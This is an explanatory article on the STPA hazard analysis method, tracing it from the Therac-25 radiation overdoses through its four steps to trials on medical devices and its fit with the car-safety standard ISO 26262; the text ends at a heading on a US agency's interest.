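# STPA beyond aviation and defence: medical devices, cars and AI systems

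## How STPA works and where it came from

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out how a system could cause an accident before one happens. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it with colleagues in the 2000s. Engineers using STPA look for commands from a person or a program that would be dangerous in the circumstances in which they are given, whether or not anything has broken, while most older methods focus on parts that might break. Engineers in aerospace and defence took it up first, followed by medical physicists and car makers. Since about 2020, a smaller number of people have tried it on online services and AI systems.

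Leveson had earlier studied a series of radiation overdoses in North American hospitals, and those cases illustrate what the older methods left out.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled linear accelerator that destroyed tumours with a beam of electrons or X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built it, and eleven went into service in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, these machines gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation. No authority held an official investigation. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) from lawsuits, depositions and the files of regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

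The machine had two modes. For shallow tumours, it sent electrons straight into the patient at a low current, while magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration. For deep tumours, it aimed a beam with about 100 times the current at a target that gave off X-rays, which a cone-shaped filter evened out and greatly weakened. A rotating turntable moved the right equipment for each mode into the beam's path. If the high current came on with the turntable in the wrong position, nothing would weaken the beam. In *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her textbook *Safeware*, Leveson (1995) calls this the basic hazard of dual-mode machines. AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had guarded against it with mechanical interlocks and independent protective circuits. In the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection.

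On 21 March 1986, at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator setting up a radiation treatment typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She corrected the entry, saw the message "beam ready" and pressed the key for "beam on". The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", with a reading of 6 dose units delivered out of 202 requested. The machine often stopped harmlessly, so she pressed the key to proceed. Later simulations indicated that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. He died five months later. In April, the same sequence killed a second patient at the clinic.

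AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the machine left out programming errors because its analysts reasoned that testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. They assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the event "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode", apparently considering only hardware faults, and justified neither figure. A search for worn or broken parts could not have exposed the danger at Tyler, where the hospital's physicist checked the machine after the first overdose and found its calibration within specification.

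The software error alone does not explain the Therac-25 deaths, because the Therac-20 contained the same error. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, fuses on a Therac-20 kept blowing whenever a new class of students arrived. The physicist Frank Borger eventually traced the problem to the students' unusual ways of editing entries on the console. The machine's protective circuits had kept the beam off every time, so the error was only a nuisance. An engineer could not have told from the code alone whether the error would be lethal in a given machine.

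### What the older methods look for

AECL's 1983 study was a fault tree. To build one, an analyst starts from a single unwanted event, such as an overdose, and works down through AND and OR gates to the component failures that could combine to produce it. Given a probability for each failure, the analyst can calculate the probability of the unwanted event.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) runs in the opposite direction. A team lists every part of a device, or every step of a procedure, then the ways each can fail and what would follow. In its common form the team also scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10 on each scale, and multiplies the scores:

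risk priority number = occurrence × severity × detectability

A high detectability score means that the failure is hard to catch. The team then works on the highest products first.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the usual method in the chemical industry, covers deviations from the design as well as failures. The team goes through a plant section by section and asks what would happen if, say, there were no flow in a pipe that should have it.

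In the *STPA Handbook*, the method's main manual, Leveson and Thomas (2018) trace all three to the habit of dividing a system into pieces or chains of events, studying those separately, and combining the results. This works when each piece behaves the same alone as in the whole and no feedback loops connect the pieces. Leveson and Thomas accept that these assumptions were true, or close enough, for the electromechanical systems of the past, but they object to relying on them for systems full of software, where parts that all meet their specifications can still combine to cause an accident.

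The Therac-25 is an imperfect example of this, because its software contained coding errors. Leveson and Turner called it fairly unusual in that respect. They wrote that most computer-related accidents came from requirements that left out some condition the software would meet. The Mars Polar Lander is a better example. Its software had to shut off the descent engines at landing, which it detected through sensitive sensors in the legs. Those sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. The effect was expected, but the software requirements didn't include it. The engines shut down while the spacecraft was still 40 metres above the ground, even though every component had done what its designers had specified.

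### STAMP: safety as a problem of control

Leveson published her alternative account of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in 2004 and expanded it in a 2012 book, *Engineering a Safer World*. According to Psych Safety's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, a short digest of the 2004 paper, one of her criticisms of the older view was that a chain of events has no natural beginning, so the investigator chooses where to stop tracing back, usually at a convenient point.

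STAMP starts from the idea that safety is an emergent property, which means it belongs to a whole system and arises from how the parts interact. Leveson (2013) compares it to gridlock in *An STPA Primer*. Nobody can tell from inspecting a single car whether it is about to get stuck, because that depends on the other cars and the road. Similarly, an engineer could examine every valve and pipe in a nuclear plant and still not know whether the plant will release radioactive material.

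If safety depends on interactions, then something has to keep the interactions within limits. Leveson calls these limits safety constraints (two aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart, for instance), and in STAMP an accident happens when the system fails to enforce them. Enforcement takes the form of a control loop, and the loop has four main elements:

- A **controller**, which may be a person, a team, an organisation or a program.
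- The **control actions**, or commands, that the controller issues.
- The **controlled process** that those commands act on.
- The **feedback** that comes back from the process.

The controller has a **process model**, its picture of the state of whatever it controls. A thermostat's model contains little more than the current temperature and the desired one. A pilot's is large, and psychologists would call it a mental model. The controller bases its commands on this model, so a controller in perfect working order can issue a disastrous command when the model doesn't match reality. The model may have been wrong from the start or, perhaps more often, the feedback that should have corrected it was late, garbled or missing.

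Real systems contain many control loops arranged in a hierarchy. A regulator constrains a manufacturer, a manager constrains an operator, and an operator constrains a machine. Two controllers can also act on the same process, which creates additional dangers. In 2002, two aircraft were converging over southern Germany when the air traffic controller told one to climb and the other to descend. The aircraft's automatic collision-avoidance devices gave the opposite instructions. Either set of instructions would have prevented a collision, but one crew followed the controller and the other followed its device, so both aircraft descended and collided.

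STAMP still covers component failure. A burst valve is one more way for a constraint to go unenforced, and Leveson treats the chain of failures as a special case of her model. She and Thomas go further and write that STAMP omits no causes at all. With a model this broad, almost anything can be redescribed as a missing control after an accident, so it is hard to see what evidence would count against it. The better test is whether the tools built on STAMP help engineers find dangers they would otherwise miss. The two main tools are CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), which investigators use after an accident, and STPA, which engineers use to look for dangers before one happens.

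### The four steps

Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps. The example below uses the "beam on" control action of a simplified radiation machine modelled on the Therac-25.

**Step 1: define the purpose of the analysis.** The analysts begin with losses. A loss involves something that stakeholders value, and it can be anything they find unacceptable: a death, environmental damage, a leak of private data. Next come the hazards. A hazard is a system state, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss if the surrounding environment is at its worst. Three requirements follow from that definition. A hazard describes the system as a whole, so "magnet fails" does not qualify; that is a possible cause. There must be some worst case in which it ends in a loss. And it must be a state that nobody wants, which rules out "beam is on", since a machine that never turns its beam on treats no one.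 The handbook's rule of thumb is no more than seven to ten hazards, each traced in brackets to its losses. For the radiation machine, a short list is enough:

- L-1: A patient dies or suffers injury from radiation.
- L-2: A patient's cancer goes undertreated.
- H-1: The machine delivers more radiation than the doctor prescribed [L-1].
- H-2: The machine delivers less radiation than the doctor prescribed [L-2].

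Inverting a hazard gives a system-level safety constraint. H-1, for example, becomes the rule that the machine must not deliver more radiation than the doctor prescribed.

**Step 2: model the control structure.** A hierarchical control structure is a model of the system made up of feedback control loops. In the diagram, authority runs from top to bottom, with commands as downward arrows and feedback as upward ones. It maps functions, not wiring. It also does not presume that anyone obeys: an arrow from operator to machine means only that a way to send the command exists. The two lowest controllers of the radiation machine look like this, with the accelerator, the turntable and the patient beneath them as the controlled process:

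| Controller | Control actions | Feedback | What its process model has to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Enter prescription, start treatment, proceed after a pause | Screen messages, displayed dose, sound and video from the treatment room | Which mode is set, how the patient is, how much dose the patient has had |
| Control software | Move turntable, set magnets and current, beam on | Turntable position switches, dose readings | Which mode the operator selected, whether all the settings match it, how much dose the machine has delivered |

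A fuller diagram would add the hospital, the manufacturer and the FDA above them, but this small one is enough to trace the operator's feedback on the day of the first Tyler overdose. The video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, so the operator's only feedback about the patient came through the machine itself.

**Step 3: identify unsafe control actions.** An unsafe control action (UCA) is a control action that will lead to a hazard, given a particular context and a worst-case environment. The context does most of the work in that definition. If a command were dangerous in every context, no engineer would include it in the design. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways in which a command can be unsafe, and analysts take each command through all four:

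| Type | Example for "beam on" |
|---|---|
| Not providing it leads to a hazard | UCA-1: The software does not provide "beam on" when the patient is in place and all settings match the prescription [H-2] |
| Providing it leads to a hazard | UCA-2: The software provides "beam on" while the current is set for X-rays and the turntable is in the electron position [H-1] |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | UCA-3: The software provides "beam on" before the turntable has finished moving into position [H-1] |
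| Stopped too soon or applied too long | UCA-4: The software continues to provide "beam on" after the patient has received the prescribed dose [H-1] |

The last type applies only to commands that have a duration. Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as provably complete, with subdivisions for commands that are too strong, too weak or in the wrong direction. Even with complete categories, a team can miss a dangerous context, and *An STPA Primer* acknowledges that Leveson knows of no way to prove a list of hazards complete, because no mathematical model of the entire system exists.

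Analysts record an unsafe control action even when a safeguard would probably stop it from doing harm. An analyst of the Therac-20 would therefore have recorded UCA-2 despite the machine's protective circuits. The record becomes useful if a later designer removes the safeguard, as AECL in effect did.

Each unsafe control action also yields a constraint on the controller. From UCA-2 the analyst gets this one: *the software must not provide "beam on" while the current and the turntable position belong to different modes.*

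**Step 4: identify loss scenarios.** Each scenario is an account of how an unsafe control action, or a hazard, could come about. Analysts ask why the controller would issue an unsafe command, and why a safe command might go wrong on its way to the process or have no effect when it gets there. The handbook lists four kinds of cause for an unsafe command: the controller physically fails, its decision rule is flawed, another controller sends it an unsafe instruction, or its process model is wrong.

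The Tyler accidents supply a scenario of that last kind for UCA-2. It goes as follows:

1. The operator enters X-ray mode by mistake and finishes the form. The software sets the current for X-rays and starts to adjust the bending magnets, which takes about eight seconds.
2. Within those seconds she goes back and changes the mode to electrons.
3. The routine that waits for the magnets checks for edits only on its first pass. It misses the change, so the current stays at the X-ray setting.
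4. A separate routine does read the new entry, and moves the turntable to the electron position.
5. The software's process model now amounts to "setup complete, settings match". In reality they do not match, and no part of the program compares them.
6. The screen shows "beam ready". The operator starts the treatment, and the software provides "beam on".

A second scenario follows from the first, but here the controller is human. The raw beam overwhelmed the instruments that measured the dose, so they gave a low reading. The operator's process model then held that the patient had received almost no dose, so it was reasonable to press the key to proceed.

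Designers use scenarios to work out what the constraint requires in practice. Here the software's record of the settings is wrong, so a check that relies on that record would miss the error. An independent mechanism has to sense the turntable's position and keep the beam off if the position is wrong. The FDA reached much the same conclusion in February 1987, after six accidents. Leveson and Turner quote its letter to AECL, in which it rejected a plan that consisted mostly of software corrections and asked for a hardware interlock on the turntable.

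This example benefits from hindsight. An analyst in 1982 would probably not have found the flaw in the eight-second delay. But the analyst could have written UCA-2 without seeing the code, knowing only that the machine has two modes and a turntable, as every engineer on the project did. The constraint follows from UCA-2 whatever the programming error is. Any advantage STPA has over a search for faults should show up in cases like this, where an analyst can easily name the dangerous command but has almost no chance of guessing its cause.

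### First uses, and a method without probabilities

In one of its first large applications, in the mid-2000s, analysts used STPA to look for ways the US ballistic missile defence system might launch an interceptor unintentionally. STPA suited this system because the worry was how its sensors, command posts and launchers would act together. Aviation raises the same concern, and the handbook's running example is an airliner's automatic brake controller, whose unsafe control actions include "provides Brake command during a normal takeoff". People at Boeing, Embraer and the US Air Force commented on drafts of the handbook, as did people at Ford, General Motors and the internet company Akamai. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) describes STPA as widely used in aviation, defence and the car industry but less so in chemical plants, where HAZOP remains common. The first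 trials on medical machines date from about 2012.

STPA does not assign the probabilities that engineers are used to from fault trees or FMEA. An analysis produces scenarios and constraints, but no estimate of how likely an accident is. Leveson left this estimate out on purpose. In *An STPA Primer*, she argues that analysts can produce one for a complex system only by omitting the causes that have no known probability, such as design flaws, software errors and human decisions made in confusing conditions. The result is a precise figure that covers only part of the risk, but people read it as the total.

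After a Therac-25 overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty position switch. It could not reproduce the fault, but it modified the switch design and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. Four of the six known accidents happened after that claim. In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns on her hip. Hospital staff considered several explanations, including her heating pad. Their physicist later wrote that, given such an improvement, they had not believed the accelerator could be at fault.

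Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, also argues that to estimate how often a specific software flaw will cause harm, an engineer would need to know so much about the flaw that fixing it would make more sense. As a precedent for doing without such estimates, she cites SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence and so excludes predictions of probability. Before the programme began in 1963, the Navy lost a submarine about every three years. In the next 54 years it lost none that the programme had certified. This shows that a demanding safety programme can manage without probabilities. It is weaker evidence that leaving them out improved safety, because SUBSAFE also changed much else about how the Navy built and maintained its submarines.

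The practical objection to STPA is that it can leave a team with no order in which to deal with its results. An FMEA team can sort its worksheet by risk priority number and start at the top, even if the scores are rough. Leveson and Thomas answer that every STPA result traces back to a loss, so a team can rank its results by how bad the loss is. That helps only when the losses differ. If a team has two hundred unsafe control actions that all trace back to "a patient dies", it must either deal with every one of them or borrow a ranking from another method.

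## First trials on medical machines, 2012 to 2018

When the first STPA trials began, makers of medical devices already followed ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, including software. ANSI's *ISO 14971:2019*, a summary of the 2019 edition from the American National Standards Institute, lists four elements: risk analysis, risk evaluation, risk control, and activities during and after production. A manufacturer identifies the hazards of its device, estimates the risk from each and judges whether it is acceptable. It then reduces the risks that are too high and monitors whether its measures work.

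ISO 14971 and STPA define a hazard differently. In the standard, a hazard is a "potential source of harm", so the radiation in a therapy machine is a hazard even when the machine is working perfectly. The standard uses "hazardous situation" for circumstances that expose people to a hazard. An STPA hazard is a state of the whole system, which is closer to a hazardous situation, so a team that uses both methods has to translate between their terms. For example, "the machine delivers more radiation than the doctor prescribed" is a hazard in STPA, but in a manufacturer's ISO 14971 file it would be a hazardous situation, and the hazard would be the radiation.

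The methods differ more seriously over probability. Under ISO 14971, a risk combines the severity of a harm with the probability that it occurs, and an annex to the standard splits that probability in two:

probability of harm = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it then causes harm. If a machine overdosed one patient in 10,000 and one overdose in ten caused an injury, the probability of harm would be 1 in 100,000 per patient. STPA estimates neither P1 nor P2. It defines a hazard as something that leads to a loss in the worst case, which amounts to setting P2 at 1.

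A manufacturer can use STPA to identify hazardous situations and their causes, and can treat the resulting safety constraints as possible risk controls. It needs another method for the risk estimates that come between these two steps. If the manufacturer cannot estimate the probability of a harm, as is often the case with software design errors, ISO 14971 allows it to list the possible consequences and work from those.

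STPA can also cover more than ISO 14971. ANSI notes that the standard does not cover decisions about using a device in a particular clinical procedure. An analyst using STPA can include the hospital and its managers in the control structure.

### Proton therapy at the Paul Scherrer Institute

One of the first trials took place at the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI), a Swiss research centre that treats cancer with protons. Unlike X-rays, protons stop at a depth that depends on their energy, so they largely spare the tissue behind a tumour. PSI's treatment facility, PROSCAN, has a single accelerator that supplies protons to four areas. Two have gantries, which rotate to aim the beam at the patient from a chosen angle.

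Martin Rejzek, an engineer at PSI and a member of the study team, described the trial at an MIT workshop in *Evaluation of STPA in the Safety Analysis of the Gantry 2* (2012). The older Gantry 1 irradiated a tumour spot by spot, with about 10,000 spots for a litre of tissue, and could switch the beam on or off in 50 microseconds. It used one magnet to steer the beam in a single direction. Gantry 2 had magnets for two directions, which made scanning faster and allowed new kinds of treatment. No operator can check individual spots at that speed, so once the beam is on, safety depends largely on automatic controllers.

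PSI had already analysed the safety of the new scanning technique with classical methods, and added STPA as a supplement. The Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) project page, *STPA for the Protontherapy Facility at PSI*, lists PSI as partner and funder. The analysis became a doctoral thesis at MIT, with Leveson among the advisers. Antoine (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Hazard Analysis (STPA) applied to the risk review*, covered five parts of PROSCAN: two of the five human controllers in a treatment, two of the four attributes of the process that the facility controls, and one of the four control loops that keep the beam aligned with its target.

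The loop for switching the beam on shows how the team worked. To judge whether a command would come too early or too late, the engineers had to decide what it would be early or late in relation to. They wrote out a normal treatment as a sequence of steps and recorded four variables after each one:

| After this step | Dose | Beam | Patient | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | Off | Out of room | Out of room |
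| Staff bring the patient in | None | Off | In room | In room |
| Staff leave | None | Off | In room | Out of room |
| Beam on | Accumulating | On | In room | Out of room |
| Beam off | As prescribed | Off | In room | Out of room |
| Staff come back | As prescribed | Off | In room | In room |
| Staff take the patient out | As prescribed | Off | Out of room | Out of room |

The analyst then moves a command up or down the sequence and reads the new state. If "beam on" comes one step early, before the staff leave, the row becomes "accumulating, on, in room, in room", and the machine irradiates the staff. The analyst does not need to know why the command might come early, but the results depend on the choice of variables. Here the dose has only three values, so a "beam off" that comes slightly late, after the patient has received too much, would not show up unless the analyst added a fourth value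 for an overdose.

The shared accelerator raised another difficulty. All four areas draw on one beam, so a separate beam allocator decides which area has control and can in effect veto requests from the others. Rejzek showed two ways of drawing this in the control structure. The choice affects the analysis because analysts will think of blocked commands in the fourth step only if the diagram includes the controller with the veto.

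Much of the work took place in workshops with the facility's engineers. The analysts prepared a control structure, a list of high-level hazards and a table of guidewords in advance. They then took the engineers through a simplified loop that showed only the relevant part of the control algorithm, the sensors and the variables passing between them. Antoine reported that in one informal workshop, system designers learned within a day to use STPA to think about parts of the system they had not yet designed.

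Rejzek called STPA very useful. He said that the team got results straightforwardly and fairly quickly, that people who were not safety experts could take part, and that the analysis raised points about components PSI had not yet developed. He said this in April 2012, when comparing the results with the existing safety analysis was still a next step. His comments are therefore good evidence of how the method felt to use, but little evidence of whether it found dangers that PSI had missed.

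The thesis did include that comparison. Antoine considered it informative about STPA's effectiveness but wrote that stronger evidence would need a more formal comparison. Antoine concluded that STPA complements fault trees and event trees (diagrams that trace what may follow from an initial event). A team could use STPA to find the areas that deserve attention and the older methods to examine them closely. An analysis of even part of PROSCAN could yield a great many scenarios, so Antoine devised a notation for recording, searching and displaying them. Antoine also reviewed the US and European rules for bringing radiotherapy devices to market and concluded that STPA would be acceptable under both.

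### Radiosurgery, and what the counts mean

After the study of a machine at PSI, the next major trial dealt with a hospital procedure and the organisation around it. *Application of systems and control theory-based hazard analysis to radiation oncology* (2016), by Pawlicki, Brown and colleagues, analysed a new form of radiosurgery, which delivers a large, precisely aimed dose of radiation to a small target, in this case inside the head.

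Before radiosurgery, a patient usually has a planning scan on a separate CT scanner. In the new procedure, staff skipped that scan and used a cone-beam CT scan, which the treatment machine can take, both to locate the target and to plan the treatment. A camera system then tracked the surface of the patient's body while the beam was on. A new procedure like this is a good candidate for STPA because a clinic has little experience from which to estimate how often each step will go wrong.

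The team drew ten control loops covering hospital and department management, the design and delivery of treatment, and service by the equipment vendor. From these, the team identified 83 unsafe control actions and 472 causal scenarios, the term radiotherapy papers use for loss scenarios.

Such figures cannot be compared with the number of failure modes in an FMEA to show which method is better, because the two methods count different things. An FMEA of a clinic usually counts the ways steps on the patient's path can fail, while STPA produces one count of dangerous commands and another of the reasons someone might give them.

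In an invented example, a therapist treats a patient from an outdated plan. An FMEA worksheet might give this one line under "load plan", with three causes in the next column. An STPA team could record it as one unsafe control action with three scenarios. The team might add a second unsafe control action for the software that offered the old plan, and a third for the manager who set the rules for replacing plans. The same danger would then count as one item in the FMEA and as three, six or more in the STPA, depending on what the team counts.

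The level of detail changes the totals too. If an analyst splits "the therapist did not see the warning" into "the screen was hidden" and "the warning was too brief", the count goes up by one, although the clinic may need only one remedy. To compare the lists fairly, an analyst would have to match entries by meaning, find the dangers that appear on only one list, and judge whether they matter.

Pawlicki and colleagues drew a more limited conclusion that did not depend on the totals. They wrote that STPA helps people understand how management decisions and hospital operations affect safety, that it produces requirements for the design of a procedure, and that it "warrants further investigation". The loops for management and vendor service support the first claim. An FMEA team could add management steps to its process map, but the method in its usual form does not prompt it to. STPA requires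 the analyst to identify who controls the therapist, and so to trace control up through the organisation.

### What makes an operator press the wrong button

An operator can act reasonably on a wrong belief about the machine, as happened with the Therac-25. A screen designer also needs to know which features of the screen would create that belief.

In 2017, Masci, Zhang and colleagues argued in *A Hazard Analysis Method for Systematic Identification of Safety Requirements* that STPA gave analysts too little help in finding the causes of unsafe control actions by human operators. Two of the four authors worked at the US Food and Drug Administration and two at a research institute and university in Portugal. Standard STPA offered three categories of cause for such actions: inadequate feedback, a mistaken mental model, and wrong or missing information from outside. The paper cited a diabetes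 app that its maker recalled in the United States because turning the phone on its side could reset the recommended dose of insulin. Analysts had to rely on their own experience to find a flaw like this.

An earlier extension, in Cameron Thornberry's 2014 MIT thesis, had divided the human controller into parts that detect and interpret feedback and a part that selects an action. Masci and colleagues agreed that this helped analysts find mental errors, but objected that it did not lead them to the software features that induce those errors. They instead divided the three standard categories into 16 narrower ones: four for feedback, nine for the mental model and three for external information. The last three all concern user manuals.

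The new categories came from usability research and from standards for medical devices. Masci, Zhang and colleagues, in *Extending STPA to Improve the Analysis of User Interface Software*, a shorter account of the work, show how they derived them. One design principle holds that an interface should be consistent. They turned this into four possible causes of an unsafe control action:

- Similar events produce different kinds of feedback.
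- The same control has different effects in similar situations.
- The software's sequence of steps does not match clinical practice.
- The user manual does not match the device.

To test the categories, the team returned to Gantry 2, using the same preliminary design documents, control model and system boundaries as the PSI study. It reported finding every interface issue from that study, and some new ones. For one unsafe control action, in which the operator gives the command to start treatment when there is no patient to treat, it listed seven issues that the PSI study had not.

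One of the seven issues concerned the alert "patient not ready", which appeared on the machine's main console but not on its remote one. An operator who saw no alert on the remote console could conclude that the patient was ready and start the treatment. The category "consistency of feedback" leads an analyst almost directly to this issue because it prompts a comparison between the two consoles. Another issue was that the software did not respond promptly to the start button, so an operator might press it several times and the machine would register each press as a separate treatment. A third was that the automatic check for a patient was off when the machine started up, and the operator had to go through several menus to turn it on.

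These results count against standard STPA as well as in favour of the extension. The PSI analysts had the same documents and control structure as the second team and had identified the relevant command, but they still missed seven ways the interface could lead an operator to misuse it. So a good control structure doesn't ensure a good list of causes, and the fourth step depends heavily on the prompts analysts use. It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the new categories, because the second team concentrated on the interface and could read the first team's results. A fresh group with an ordinary usability checklist might also have found more.

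Masci and colleagues then converted each issue into a requirement. The missing alert became the rule that all consoles must display it. They translated eight such requirements into the language of PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs, using a procedure from an earlier study of infusion pumps for pain relief. In simplified form, their definition for the alert reads:

safe(s) = if the machine is on in state s, and its record shows the patient as not ready, then both consoles display the patient's status

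They used induction to prove that this holds in every state the machine can reach. They showed that it holds when the machine turns on, and that if it holds in one state, it also holds in any state that can follow. PVS confirmed the proofs for all eight requirements.

The proofs apply to a small reference model that the team wrote to satisfy the requirements, not to Gantry 2's own software. They show that the eight rules are precise and that one design can satisfy them all. A manufacturer would still have to compare its real software with the model.

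The rule about alerts also has a gap, because it applies only when the machine's *record* shows the patient as not ready. In one of the team's own scenarios, an experimental mode always sets that record to "ready", which suppresses the alert. Software with this fault would satisfy the formula above, because the condition that triggers the alert never occurs. STAMP would lead an analyst to expect this gap, since the error is in the process model and a proof that takes the process model as given cannot detect it.

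The team did not specify which of the requirements a manufacturer should implement. They wrote that the decision depends on the level of risk, which can be estimated with a standard risk matrix (a grid of probability against severity). Even with the 16 new categories and a set of machine-checked proofs, the manufacturer still needs the estimates that ISO 14971 calls for and STPA does not provide.

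### Insulin pumps and mobile phones

Other researchers adapted STPA for devices that affect one another. According to Masci and colleagues, Procter and Hatcliff used it in 2014 on medical devices that work together as one system, and added guidance for finding unsafe control actions and their causes in such systems. Devices can also interfere with each other without being connected. In the 2020s, Gonzalez-Atienza, Vanoost and colleagues extended STPA to cover electromagnetic interference and tried the extended method on an insulin pump in *Electromagnetic Hazard Analysis Technique based on System-Theoretic Process Analysis*.

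They had real incidents to work from. In February 2006, a hospital patient's mobile phone rang, and the nurse at the bedside noticed that an infusion pump was showing 120 millilitres an hour instead of the prescribed 20. The nurse caught the change within a minute, and the patient was not harmed. That June, a pump delivering a blood thinner stopped when a relative used a phone near it.

In the pump the team analysed, a microcontroller sends two signals to a motor that pushes the plunger of a syringe. One is a train of electrical pulses, each turning the motor by one step, and the other sets the direction. A sensor measures the patient's blood glucose and reports it to the microcontroller, which adjusts the motor's speed. The team added a step to STPA in which the analyst lists likely sources of interference around the device, such as phones, wireless tags and patient monitors. They then considered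 what would happen if interference struck the controller, the command's path or the part that receives the command. For example, if a phone added extra pulses to the train, the motor would run too fast and the patient would get too much insulin, even though the microcontroller had sent the right command.

This addition is useful because an analyst can easily stop after finding that the command was correct when it left the controller. It is weak evidence that STPA discovers new dangers, though, because the team set out to identify scenarios like those in the incident reports and so already knew much of what it was looking for.

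The published analysis also contains a contradiction. Under one unsafe control action, a falsely high glucose reading makes the pump deliver more insulin, as expected. In the scenario that the team traces to it, the same false reading makes the pump deliver less. The analysis links the two entries, as STPA requires, but the link shows only that an analyst connected them, and someone still has to check that they agree.

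Gonzalez-Atienza and colleagues also tried to prioritise their results. They rated each loss as critical, moderate or negligible, using criteria based on ISO's guidance for applying ISO 14971, so that each scenario would take its priority from the losses it led to. Leveson and Thomas recommend much the same approach, but here it could not rank the hazards, because all five in the published list lead to at least one critical loss. Too much insulin can cause convulsions and too little can cause a coma, and a pump that stops, runs backwards or fails to sound its alarm can also lead to a critical loss.

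### How much a single case can settle

Leveson advised on the PSI thesis and co-wrote the radiosurgery study. Masci and colleagues worked outside her group, but they tested their own categories. People who develop or favour a method tend to apply it with more skill and patience than a typical user, and they also decide which of its findings count as important.

A single trial is enough to show that analysts can draw control loops for a hospital's management, or that engineers can do useful work with STPA after a day's instruction, even if the people running the trial hoped it would succeed. But to test whether STPA finds dangers that other methods miss, two teams of similar skill would have to analyse the same device from the same documents in the same number of hours, and someone who did not know which method each team had used would have to judge the results.

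Even that would measure only the quality of the lists. It is harder to establish whether patients are safer, because the accidents STPA is meant to prevent are rare. Overdoses were uncommon even on the Therac-25, so a single proton gantry could run for years without a serious overdose even if nobody had applied STPA to it.

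## Fitting STPA into ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard

Car engineers took up STPA at about the same time as medical physicists, and General Motors was applying it by 2013. The car industry's own safety standard, ISO 26262, had only come out in November 2011. Like ISO 14971 for medical devices, it requires manufacturers to rate risks, but STPA doesn't produce ratings.

ISO 26262 is voluntary, but car makers have good reason to follow it. Mallya (2015), in the McMaster University master's thesis *Using STPA in an ISO 26262 compliant process*, points to German product liability law. If a malfunction injures someone, the manufacturer can escape liability only if the state of the art at the time of sale could not have revealed the problem. A company that had ignored ISO 26262 would struggle to make that argument. Engineers who wanted to use STPA therefore had to show that it could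 produce the documents the standard requires.

### What the standard covers

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, to road vehicles. The first edition, published in 2011, applied to electrical, electronic and software systems in production passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes. A 2018 revision extended it to trucks, buses and motorcycles, but engineers working out how to combine it with STPA mostly used the 2011 edition.

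The standard deals with *functional safety*, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electronics. A system malfunctions if it fails, or if it behaves in a way that departs from its "design intent". Hazard analysis comes in the concept phase, before detailed design:

1. Engineers define the **item**, which is the system under analysis, such as the throttle or the battery controls.
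2. They identify the hazards that a malfunction of the item could create for the whole vehicle, such as unintended deceleration.
3. They combine each hazard with an **operational situation**, such as driving on a highway. The combination is a **hazardous event**.
4. They rate each event, which gives it an **automotive safety integrity level (ASIL)** from A to D. D is the most demanding.
5. They write a **safety goal** for each event with an ASIL, and the goal takes the same ASIL.
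6. They work out what the parts of the design must do to meet the goals. The results are the functional safety requirements.

Steps 2 to 5 make up the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). A higher ASIL places stricter requirements on the design and on the manufacturer's checks. Events rated below ASIL A are classed as "quality management" (QM), for which the standard adds no safety requirements.

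### How an event gets its rating

Engineers classify each hazardous event on three scales. Severity is the harm to the people involved. Exposure is how much of the time the vehicle is in a situation where the event could occur. Controllability is how well the driver, or others at risk, can still avoid the harm.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
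| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simple to control |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | (none) | High probability | (none) |

The standard has a lookup table for turning the three classes into an ASIL. As long as none of the classes is 0, the table follows a simple rule. Add the three class numbers:

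S + E + C = 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and 6 or less gives QM

*Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System* (Becker, Nasser and Attioui, 2020) rated a sudden loss of power in an electric car travelling at more than 130 km/h, in heavy traffic, on a slippery road with poor visibility. Another vehicle could hit the car from behind and kill someone, so severity was S3. Cars spend about 1% of their operating time in such conditions, so exposure was E2. The driver would have to steer out of the traffic, which is hard at that speed, so controllability was C3. The three ratings add up to 8, which corresponds to ASIL B. A hazard takes the highest ASIL it receives in any situation, and loss of power reached ASIL D in other situations.

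HARA takes the malfunction as given and rates what could follow from it, so none of the three scales measures how likely the malfunction is. This makes ISO 26262 a better match for STPA than ISO 14971, because a manufacturer using ISO 14971 also has to estimate how often the hazardous situation arises. Leveson considers that estimate hardly worth attempting for a software flaw.

Unlike HARA, STPA still assumes the worst surroundings, which in HARA's terms means rating every event E4 for exposure and C3 for controllability. The ASIL would then depend only on severity, with S1 giving ASIL B, S2 giving C and S3 giving D.

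### The US agency's interest

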